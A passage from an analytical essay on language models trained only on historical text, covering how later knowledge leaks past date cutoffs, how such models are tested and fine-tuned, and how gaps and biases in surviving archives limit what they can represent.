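$$\text{surprise} \;=\; \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

$P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and a byte is roughly one letter or space. Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On a different set of events, which another team compiled, talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for those after it. At these averages, a 100-letter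 description of a later event would be about $10^{14}$ times less probable than one of an earlier event. These results show that talkie predicted descriptions of later events less well, but they don't measure how well it would reason about those events.

A programming test comes closer to that. Levine and colleagues showed historical models a few Python functions in the prompt and asked them to write new ones. The task came from a new field as well as a later period, since there were no digital computers in 1930. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The historical models did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

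In their best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies an example with small random changes will also sometimes flip the right sign, especially over 100 attempts.

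This is also the closest thing to a test of Byrnes's claim that a model with no linear algebra in its training could not learn the subject from a textbook in its prompt. The models learned very little, which mildly supports his claim. But they were small, and they were given only a few examples and no explanation of what a program is.

Talkie also scored lower than its twin on standard tests of AI models. The gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that transcription errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

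Leong hopes that training on a well-chosen exemplar will give a model a sense of when a case is outside the exemplar's experience. Talkie shows little of this in its writing. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud said that, as far as the team can tell, the model can't work out its cutoff date. Its answers included a confident claim to the team that talking pictures would never replace silent films, and a claim to a user that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. The rise in surprise shows that unfamiliar events do affect the model's probabilities. A developer could use the surprise measurement as a warning, but would have to take it from outside the model.

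### TypewriterLM and 2,344 events

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, the 7.2-billion-parameter TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. To check the cutoff, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025 and measured surprise as the talkie team had. TypewriterLM's surprise averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. A modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat over the whole period.

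They then asked each model whether it knew of an event, what it was, and when it took place. They kept 1,744 events that a modern model could identify correctly, and that model also marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The looser one required only the detail. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the strict standard and the second for the looser one:

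| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

A low count in the last column is weak evidence against leakage if the model also scored low in the column before it. TypewriterLM failed to recall most events that its training texts could legitimately cover, so it would also fail to recall most events that had leaked in. By the strict standard, it recalled one of the 1,168 later events. If it recalls leaked events about as rarely as legitimate ones, this suggests that around 16 had leaked. The number could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer documents. Talkie's zero is stronger evidence against leakage because it recalls legitimate events more often.

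Luo and colleagues also found that some of the apparent weakness of historical models comes from the language of the tests. They used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing the scenes that needed modern knowledge hardly changed the scores. They then had a modern model rewrite scenes in the prose of around 1800, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, the rewriting can't simply have made the questions easier or harder.

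A developer who builds the physician's model by fine-tuning a modern model to read and write eighteenth-century English may therefore weaken its common sense.

### How later knowledge gets in

Library catalogues are one source of leaks. A catalogue may date a journal by the year it started, so a volume published decades later passes a filter that checks only that date. TypewriterLM could give the date when Czechoslovakia became a republic, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the US House of Representatives whose catalogue date is 1789.

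Old books can also contain new introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that transcription programs based on language models tend to insert modern facts into the old text they transcribe. They used older software and a filter for anachronisms, but these didn't keep out all modern information. A smaller version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

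The most detailed account of a failed date cutoff concerns classical Chinese. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model without any text from after 1840, but the available books had no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it added the next reign, which began after the cutoff.

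Liu then had a modern language model date about 9,600 books from their titles and opening lines, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. The new model no longer continued the list correctly. But a search for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules hadn't checked for found at least four late books, along with a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

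None of Liu's tests of the finished model revealed this contamination. The model's surprise rose for later events, starting around the 1820s, because the court records that dominate that part of the collection stop in 1820. When Liu trained another model with later court records added, its surprise at later events rose much less. The surprise test therefore measures how well a model's sources cover a period, and it can miss a few hundred leaked pages.

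Leaked facts are also easier to detect than leaked social values, which Luo and colleagues point out their tests would miss. A wrong date for Czechoslovakia is easy to spot, but when a model of 1913 expresses a tolerant opinion, it may be repeating a liberal writer of 1913 or a preface from 1970 that slipped into the training data. Anyone using such a model to learn how people would have judged a new case needs to know which source the opinion came from.

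### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained only on text up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests a general version to test whether an AI system can rediscover known breakthroughs independently.

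In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out what follows from given rules, and abduction invents an explanation. Zahavy thinks language models lack the mechanism for the most creative form of abduction, in which no existing text supplies a template, so he expects them to fail at it.

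General relativity is his main case because hardly any data required it. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts the argument, Newton's physics had passed extremely precise tests. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to rethink space and time, and would probably have proposed an unseen planet too. Einstein arrived at his theory by imagining what a falling person would feel, years before measurements confirmed it.

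This is a more accurate description of how a model is trained than of what a trained model can write. Training reduces errors in predicting text, but the text of 1911 includes thought experiments, and a model that has learned to write them might write a new one. AI systems have solved several famous open problems in mathematics since Zahavy wrote in January 2026, but those solutions don't refute him, because a proof starts from agreed axioms and he is asking where new axioms come from.

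He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. The result of the test therefore depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose a researcher describes a physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space, and mentions that objects in it fall to the floor as they do on Earth. If the model answers that acceleration and gravity are alike, it has mostly restated the prompt, because the hard part was choosing to think about the elevator.

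Michael Hla has trained models with suitable cutoffs, but they are too weak for a convincing test. GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters and was pretrained only on text from before 1900, scored 23.9% on the harder part of a grade-school science test in Luo and colleagues' comparison. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about the same. If a model this weak produced a sentence that sounded like modern physics, that would be poor evidence that it had reasoned its way there. Luo and colleagues also note that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models wrote freely, and those answers could contain traces of later physics.

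A second version has a cutoff of 1905, just before Einstein published special relativity. According to *GPT-1905*, a model card by mhla (Hla's user name), the model was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers, and its knowledge covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not the photon. The five-year change in cutoff alters the test considerably, because Planck took the first step towards quantum theory in 1900. The training text still lacks much of what Einstein read, since it is in English and he worked largely from physics journals in German.

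Even a perfect historical model might fail to produce general relativity, simply because it imitates its sources accurately. A model trained to imitate the physicists of 1911 should write what they would have written, and almost none of them were about to produce the theory. Leong claims that people invent new principles when the old ones don't fit, and that a model of the right person would do the same. To test that, a researcher could fine-tune a capable 1911 model on Einstein's own papers and letters up to that year, then compare it with a copy fine-tuned on his colleagues' papers.

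### Making a modern model write like the past

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so it would be convenient to use a modern model instead. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tests the two obvious ways of doing this.

The first was prompting. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to estimate when a text was written then dated the continuations. Its estimates for GPT-4o's clustered in the twenty-first century, and giving the model 20 examples instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model that a member of the team had helped pretrain on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the style of the real passages closely, although its continuations made less sense.

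The second method was fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini. After training on about 2,000 period passages, it matched the real distribution of dates as well as GPT-1914 did. Underwood and colleagues suspected that the dating program detected only surface style, so they turned to human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, which doctors often blamed on a fungus then and attribute to a vitamin deficiency now. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on question-and-answer pairs made from these passages, always testing it on ones left out of its training.

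Expert readers then saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the real one:

| Source of the answer | How often readers chose it |
|---|---|
| Real text, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 4% |

At the same odds, readers choosing only between the real text and the fine-tuned model's would pick the real text about 65% of the time. Fine-tuning cost about $30 and brought the model's writing much closer to the real text, but readers could still often tell the difference. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that only pretraining on period text might be reliable.

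Their later work makes that conclusion less certain. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. The test avoids famous authors whose work modern models might have memorised. Each question describes a setting, such as a history of education in India written by an Indian nationalist in 1922, and asks for an answer that fits it.

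One of the two scoring methods checks which of several answers a model gives the highest probability, and talkie did best on it. On fill-in-the-gap questions, talkie ranked the real answer first 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its web-trained twin. Fine-tuning on period text raised a small Qwen model from 8.6% to 36.2%. On questions where the answer depends on the writer's social position, talkie scored 24.9%, the fine-tuned Qwen model 14.9% and the original Qwen model 9.5%. Fine-tuning thus brought Qwen most of the way to talkie's score where style and local logic matter, but only about a third of the way where outlook matters. The models differ in size, so this comparison is suggestive at best, and even talkie's score may not be far above guessing.

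The other way is to let models write their own answers, which Claude models then compare with the real ones. This reversed the ranking:

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Authentic style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 23.7 |

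A real passage would average 90 on writing in context, and GPT-6 still scores noticeably lower. Underwood and colleagues say recent models exaggerate whatever seems foreign about the past, with misplaced "thees" and unusually pious women. But when reasoning models were shown one of their own poor answers next to the real one, each chose the real one between 71% and 84% of the time. Underwood and colleagues think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from more self-checking of this kind rather than from hiding modern knowledge.

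The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is the closest to what Leong proposes, and its results should make developers cautious. Fine-tuning on period text made its style almost indistinguishable from authentic period writing and improved its writing in context, but made it much worse at filling gaps, which requires following the logic of a passage. Readers would probably trust it more than GPT-6 because its style seems authentic.

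GPT-6's approach has a weakness of its own. When Underwood and colleagues gave an earlier model, GPT-5.4, the wrong description of the setting for each question, its score on writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The model was using the description, but it kept about four fifths of its score without a correct one, so much of a high score may come from sounding generally plausible for the period. The reference answers also come almost entirely from texts of the time. The test includes 62 questions that require knowledge nobody had yet, but a model is supposed to respond to those by admitting uncertainty or declining to answer. The test therefore measures how well a model reconstructs the past, but not how it would reason about questions nobody asked at the time.

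### Modern models as judges and conversation partners

The developers of a historical model also have to teach it to answer questions. Levine and colleagues did this for talkie in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works.
2. They had it answer many kinds of request and trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
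3. They fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

In the second step, Claude judges the answers but doesn't write them, so its preferences can shape the model even without passing on modern facts. After that step, a smaller version of talkie answered in the lists typical of web articles. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie anachronistic, and they hope to use historical models as the judges in future.

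There is no clear sign that Claude also passed on facts. By Luo and colleagues' looser standard, training talkie for conversation raised its recall of events before 1931 about sixfold, from 8.8% to 53.3%, and its recall of later events threefold, from 0.3% to 0.9%. Both scores could have risen because the model had learned to answer questions.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM with a rule about vocabulary. If $y$ is an answer in the training set, $V(p)$ the words of the old passage it is based on and $A$ a short list of words such as "the" and "this", then

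$$\text{words}(y) \;\subseteq\; V(p) \cup A$$

A program discarded every answer that broke the rule. This filtering reduced usefulness only slightly. A version trained on only 1,030 examples that passed the filter was preferred to GPT-1900 in 46.5% of comparisons on ordinary requests, even though GPT-1900 had learned from unrestricted modern answers.

But old words can express modern opinions. Every word of "The mother should decide" was available to an eighteenth-century physician, though he might have found the idea absurd. Modern models also helped choose which of the permitted answers were good enough to keep, so modern taste could still influence the selection.

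### Four conditions for trusting the results

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, set out what researchers must establish before they draw conclusions from people's conversations with a historical model:

1. The texts must support the claims that researchers make for the model. What survives in print is a partial record, and a model trained on it doesn't reveal what the population believed.
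2. The cutoff must hold for the whole system that people use, including its prompts, search tools and safety filters. Asking the model whether it knows about later events can't establish this.
3. Researchers must report how they chose the questions and answers, because those choices can create the contrast between past and present that they later report as a finding.
4. The comparison must support the explanation. A historical model also differs from a modern one in style, ability and willingness to answer, so an effect may come from any of these.

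Their own experiment shows how hard the conditions are to meet. They had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict how the model would complete sentences on moral questions, including one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her. Before and after this task, participants rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest. Most studies find that people think morals have declined.

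After participants talked to talkie, their average rating of people who lived 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. With GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The belief in moral decline disappeared in the talkie group. People evidently change their minds about the past after a short session with a historical model, so it matters more that the model represents the past fairly.

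The experiment can't show that talkie's 1930 cutoff caused the effect. Talkie has some knowledge from after 1930, and Claude shaped how it answers. For each sentence, the researchers also picked one completion from many samples as the model's official answer, though they favoured the position that appeared most often. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable than talkie, so Yakura and colleagues attribute the effect to talkie as a whole and not to its cutoff alone.

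Talkie's web-trained twin would be a closer comparison, although its training text differs from talkie's in kind as well as date. The pair could also help test whether models apply the reasoning they learn from exemplars to new situations. A researcher could fine-tune both models on the letters of a doctor who wrote in the 1920s, then ask them whether a surgeon should take a kidney from a healthy person to save a relative, an operation surgeons first performed successfully in the 1950s. The prompt would have to explain the operation to talkie. If both models weighed the risk to the donor in the doctor's characteristic way, and copies trained on other doctors' letters didn't, the first doctor's letters would be the likely source of that reasoning. If only the twin gave a sensible answer, it probably learned that answer from the web.

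## What the historical record leaves out

The kidney experiment would work only if the doctor's letters show how he weighed a risk, and historical records often show this poorly. Most writing from the past has disappeared, machines garble part of what survives, and educated people wrote most of the rest. Even a complete archive contains only the reasoning its author noticed and chose to write down.

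### How much survives

Socrates wrote nothing, so his reasoning is known only through other writers, chiefly Plato and Xenophon. Confucius's followers collected his sayings in the *Analects*, which has about 16,000 Chinese characters. Modern authors can leave millions of words. The table compares some of these records with the amounts of text that developers have used in training, although characters and tokens are only roughly comparable:

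| Text | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Socrates's own writings | None |
| The *Analects* | 16,000 characters |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 750,000 tokens |
| Dennett's books and articles, as used to fine-tune GPT-3 | 3 million tokens |
| Anthropic's examples of advice on dilemmas | 3 million tokens |
| TypewriterLM's pretraining text | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie's pretraining text | 260 billion tokens |

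Dennett left about as much text as Anthropic needed to change how Claude behaves, so a prolific modern author can leave enough for a fine-tuning set. The *Analects* is only about a fiftieth the size of LIMA's small set, but it could still change a model a great deal, since fine-tuning on 208 bird names was enough to bring out a nineteenth-century persona. However, a small set mostly moves a model towards a type of person it can already imitate. A model trained on the *Analects* might imitate the Chinese sage of popular books, who may have little in common with Confucius.

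To learn how one person differs from the type, a model needs records of decisions, and long texts can contain very few. Suppose the physician recommended caution in all $n$ of the letters in which he faced something truly new. The lowest underlying rate of caution $p$ that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With one such letter, $p$ is 5%, so the letter is almost no evidence of how consistently he was cautious. With ten letters it is 74%, and it takes about 60 to reach 95%. The length of the letters doesn't affect the result. The formula assumes that the cases are independent and of a similar kind, which is doubtful for a man who spent a decade arguing about a single disease.

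Short records also omit the circumstances of a decision. In one passage of the *Analects*, two disciples ask whether they should act immediately on what they have been taught. Confucius tells Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first, but tells Ran You to go ahead. When a third disciple asks why the answers differ, Confucius explains that Ran You holds back and needed urging, while Zilu has the energy of two people and needed restraining. If the third disciple had not asked, the record would contain a plain contradiction, and a model trained on it could only learn to give each answer half the time.

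### Errors in transcription

Everything printed or written before computers must be transcribed before a model can learn from it. Levine and colleagues measured how machine transcription affects that learning. They trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results over 63 tests. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the output of ordinary text-recognition software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning up common errors with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

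In one example, a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Scarecrow remarks that everything around him is green, while the Munchkins' favourite colour was blue. The software dropped both "green" and "blue", so the sentence lost its point. Similar errors in a medical letter could remove a dose or the word "not".

These errors probably affect some writers more than others. Levine and colleagues found that the older software works poorly on anything except simple layouts and clean scans, so errors are likely to be more common in cheap newspapers and badly printed pamphlets than in well-made books.

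This is the easiest gap to close, though, for a developer training a model to imitate one person, because a historian can transcribe 300 letters by hand. The loss matters more for a period model like talkie. Nobody can transcribe hundreds of billions of words by hand, and a weak period model would be a poor base for training on the letters.

### Whose writing survives

Large collections of old text often come from few sources. Luo and colleagues report that 97.68% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Institutional Books, a collection digitised from Harvard Library. The speech of ordinary people appears mainly in trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which make up 0.07% of the text. Pamphlets and written dialogues each make up less than 0.01%.

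To build Chronologic, a test of how well models represent the past, Underwood and colleagues drew books at random from the same Harvard-based collection, then removed famous authors. They also searched for missing perspectives and added women's writing, a former slave's memoir, and works in English from publishers in cities such as Bombay and Peking. Without those additions, the test would have had most of the same gaps as TypewriterLM and could hardly have revealed them.

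In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, mostly British. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of the collection. Essays and letters, where a developer would look for someone thinking through a decision, make up 1.6%, and philosophy makes up 0.8%.

The collection contains "he", "him" and "his" 218 million times and "she" and "her" 43.7 million times, a ratio of 4.99 to 1. The ratio somewhat exaggerates how much more the texts discuss men, because writers of the time also used "he" for people in general. It also measures whom the texts discuss, not who wrote them.

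Archives in some languages are barely accessible to computers. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) assessed 300 writing systems from throughout history and found that current software fully supports only 29. Of the 158 still in use, 60 lack complete support. Text in Adlam, a script for the Fulani language of West Africa, takes about twenty times as many tokens as English to express the same content. Fukui traces the pattern to empires that suppressed local scripts, but calls the statistical evidence for this explanation suggestive.

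Fukui also asked four language models from different companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about these scripts. On 172 of them, all four gave the same wrong answer. About four fifths of those errors attributed a feature to a script that doesn't have it, most often a religious use. Different models can therefore invent the same detail where the record has a gap, so agreement between advisers from different laboratories would be weak evidence that they had an exemplar's view right.

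Some gaps in individual archives are deliberate. Jane Austen's sister Cassandra burned or cut up many of Jane's letters, and only about 160 survive. A physician's family may likewise have thrown out letters in which he admitted a fatal mistake, though those letters would be among the most valuable for training.

A laboratory choosing examples of human reasoning can draw only on people who wrote a lot and whose papers somebody kept. A midwife might have had better judgement than the physician in her town, but if she left no writing, the laboratory can't choose her.

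### Reasoning that never reached the page

In a 1963 radio talk called *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the scientific paper is a fraud because it misrepresents the thinking that led to the discovery, though he was not accusing anyone of faking results. The standard paper described methods and results first and drew conclusions at the end, as if the scientist had collected facts with an open mind and then derived a theory from them. Medawar thought that scientists begin with a guess and use it to decide what to look for, and he suggested putting the discussion first.

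A published paper can leave out much of the judgement behind its results. In his 1913 paper on the electron's charge, Robert Millikan reported on 58 oil drops and stated that they were all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days. The historian Gerald Holton later found many others in Millikan's notebooks, with comments on which runs were beautiful enough to publish and which were too far off to use. Millikan's defenders argue that he had good reasons for most of the exclusions and that they hardly changed his result. If they are right, the comments record an expert deciding when to distrust a measurement, and a model trained on the published paper would not learn how he did it.

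This is one likely reason why models learned mathematics less well from human-written solutions than from machine-generated traces. It also suggests that developers should choose notebooks, drafts and letters written before a decision over a book written afterwards to defend it.

People may not know how they reached a decision, even when they try to report it honestly. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

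Nisbett and Wilson described an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to set one swinging. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident, and most of them solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped. One of the others, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their choices often supply a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

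K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that how accurately people report their own thinking depends on what researchers ask and when. People who say their thoughts aloud while solving a problem can report them accurately, because the thoughts are still in short-term memory. Talking may slow them down but usually doesn't change how they solve it. But people who are asked later why they did something have to infer the cause. Ericsson and Simon accepted that thinking aloud can't capture steps that never enter awareness, which are especially common in tasks that people have practised until they are automatic.

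The physician's letters are more like the shoppers' explanations than like thinking aloud. He wrote them hours or weeks after the decision, sometimes to persuade a worried father. By then he had treated so many fevers that much of his skill was probably automatic.

Leaving out the real causes of the doctor's decisions harms a model if those causes were better than the reasons he gave. If he chose a treatment because he disliked a rival but gave a sound medical argument for it, a model that follows the argument may reason better than he did. If he recognised a dangerous fever from a child's colour but mentioned only how long the fever had lasted, the model would miss what made his advice good. A reader of the letters usually can't tell these cases apart.

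### Questions that past thinkers never faced

In his 1969 essay *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner argued that historians of political thought too often expect a classic author to have had a doctrine on each of the subject's standard topics, and then build one from scattered remarks. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer whom some scholars credited with a view on the separation of powers. Marsilius could not have intended to contribute to that debate, because it began long after his death. Skinner thought that understanding a text requires knowing what its author was doing by writing it, such as answering a particular opponent, and that nobody can mean something they lack the concepts for.

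By Skinner's standard, it would be a mistake to say that the physician favoured gene editing or that his letter on inoculation anticipated the case for it. The letter addressed whether to give a healthy child a mild case of smallpox to prevent a worse one later, as part of a dispute with particular doctors. A model that writes "I would permit it" in his voice makes the same mistake, and can do so thousands of times a day.

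Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* applies the essay to AI. It loosely compares pretraining, which treats all tokens alike and has no built-in way to track when they were written, to historians who compare texts as if they existed outside time. That description fits the training procedure, but models do learn to associate words with periods, as the experiment with bird names showed.

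Someone who only wants good advice could answer that it doesn't matter what the physician meant. Part of what he wrote extends to new cases. If he held that no one should expose a healthy child to a risk without the parents' consent, that rule covers risks he had never heard of. But it doesn't settle whether an embryo counts as a child, which the user needs to know. Whoever extends the rule to embryos, whether a historian, a developer or a model, is responsible for that step, and the physician's reputation doesn't support it.

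Skinner, quoted in Inference Magazine, went further and called it "something like a moral error" to demand that past thinkers solve present problems. In his view, studying them is valuable because it shows which of our own ideas are necessary and which are products of our circumstances. A model of the physician could serve that purpose by showing that his idea of a patient did not include embryos, so it would be most useful when it failed to answer the question.

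### Simulating past populations

Some psychologists hope to use historical models to study whole populations. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposes using them in behavioural science. In a Scientific American interview, *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Michael Varnum explained that psychologists can't give questionnaires to Romans or Vikings, so they rely on indirect evidence such as marriage records or the words in books. Researchers might be able to run experiments on a model trained on a society's texts in place of its people.

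Varnum's main evidence comes from the present. When researchers had ChatGPT stand in for the participants in 70 large survey experiments, its results correlated at about 0.9 with those of real people. But researchers could calculate that figure only because they also had the real people's answers, which they wouldn't have for Vikings.

Surveys around the world find that men and women differ on average in how many sexual partners they want. Varnum would be more confident that this difference is part of human nature if models of ancient societies showed it too, and this is one of the uses he would most like to try. But men wrote most of the ancient texts that survive. When a model trained on them answers as a woman, it may reproduce what educated men believed about women, so the result could seem to confirm the hypothesis even if it were false.

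Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that historical language models capture the structure of surviving archives, which depends on who could write, which genres they used and what people preserved. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, about how people in a period discussed something, and about the population. Each step up needs evidence beyond the model.

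The kinds of people a model writes about can depend on when its training texts were written. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) used 593 bestselling novels to fine-tune a separate model for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They had the models complete sentences, such as one about a company's chief executive, and counted the kinds of people who appeared. Women's share of leadership roles rose from 8% in the 1950s model to 22% in the 2010s model. References to same-sex relationships rose from 0% in the 1980s model to 10% in the 2000s model.

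These claims are plausible for bestsellers, but if the second were applied to the whole population, it would mean that nobody in the 1980s had a same-sex partner. We know from other sources that this is false, but a reader might not notice an equally large error about the 1480s.

Varnum accepts that old texts overrepresent the educated elite and calls this a vexing problem. As partial remedies, he suggests adjusting the answers using what psychologists know about the effects of social class today, and comparing them with other historical evidence. The adjustment assumes that class affected people in the past much as it does now, but the models were supposed to help answer questions like that. The comparison is sounder, but it works best where historians already have good evidence and need the model least.

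Underwood and colleagues say that a model of people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different kind of test from theirs, one that would be very hard to build. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen makes a more modest claim for the period model talkie, which he says offers "a simulated collectivity" and not the consciousness of any single person. An exemplar has to be a single person, so a developer can't get one from a period model without adding that person's own record.

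### Correcting a biased record or preserving it

Researchers disagree about what to do with a record they know to be unrepresentative. Grigorian and Yaghoobian want to preserve it, which they call "archival honesty". They argue that a Victorian model without Victorian prejudices would be useless for studying empire, because it would hide how people justified it. They mapped 50 terms connected with civilisation and empire, and found "progress" near "dominion" and "conquest" in their model but near "improvement" and "invention" in a modern one. The map is weak evidence, since they picked the terms and the modern model is of a different type, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

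Madhusudan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They found that the biases of their fine-tuned models came mainly from the novels, whose authors were mostly white men, and they take this as a reason to train models on more diverse and representative text. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since Madhusudan and colleagues are thinking of models that people will use, while Grigorian and Yaghoobian are thinking of models that historians will study.

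Preserving the historical record is not entirely neutral. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of Grigorian and Yaghoobian's collection because governments printed them, libraries kept them and someone scanned them, not because Victorians devoted 37% of their writing to Parliament and the law. A model that faithfully reproduces the collection reproduces those decisions as well as the prejudices of the time.

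Correction has a cost that a small example makes clear. Suppose that women wrote 50 of the 1,000 texts in an archive, and a developer wants men's and women's writing to count equally. Each woman's text then needs 19 times the weight of a man's. Statisticians estimate how much information remains after such weighting with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(950 \cdot 1 + 50 \cdot 19)^2}{950 \cdot 1^2 + 50 \cdot 19^2} = 190$$

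where $w_i$ is the weight of text $i$. The 1,000 texts are now worth about as much as 190 equally weighted ones, and the habits of 50 unusual women stand for all women. For people who left no texts, no weight helps, because there is nothing to multiply.

Labeling texts by whose view they give avoids some of these choices. One question in Underwood and colleagues' test is how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India. A British government commission reported in 1882 that his advocacy was decisive. In 1922 the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. The question specifies whose view the model should give, so nobody has to decide how much each should count. A developer could label training texts in the same way and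 let users ask for either view.

The same issue arises on a smaller scale when a model is trained on one person's reasoning. If the physician ignored what poor patients told him about their symptoms, a historian would want the model to reproduce that habit, but a patient would not. To remove it, the developer would have to decide which of the physician's judgements depended on it. After enough such edits, the model would give better advice, but there would be less reason to call it a model of the physician.

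### Remedies for a thin record

In an essay on wise advisers, Leong suggests several ways to cope with missing data. The simplest is the test on withheld texts, which works only if the base model hasn't already read them. Underwood and colleagues chose 16 little-known books, hid names that a reader couldn't guess from the context, and asked four modern models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. But Underwood and colleagues say it is now too late to create a truly secret test set, because the past is finite and much of it is already public.

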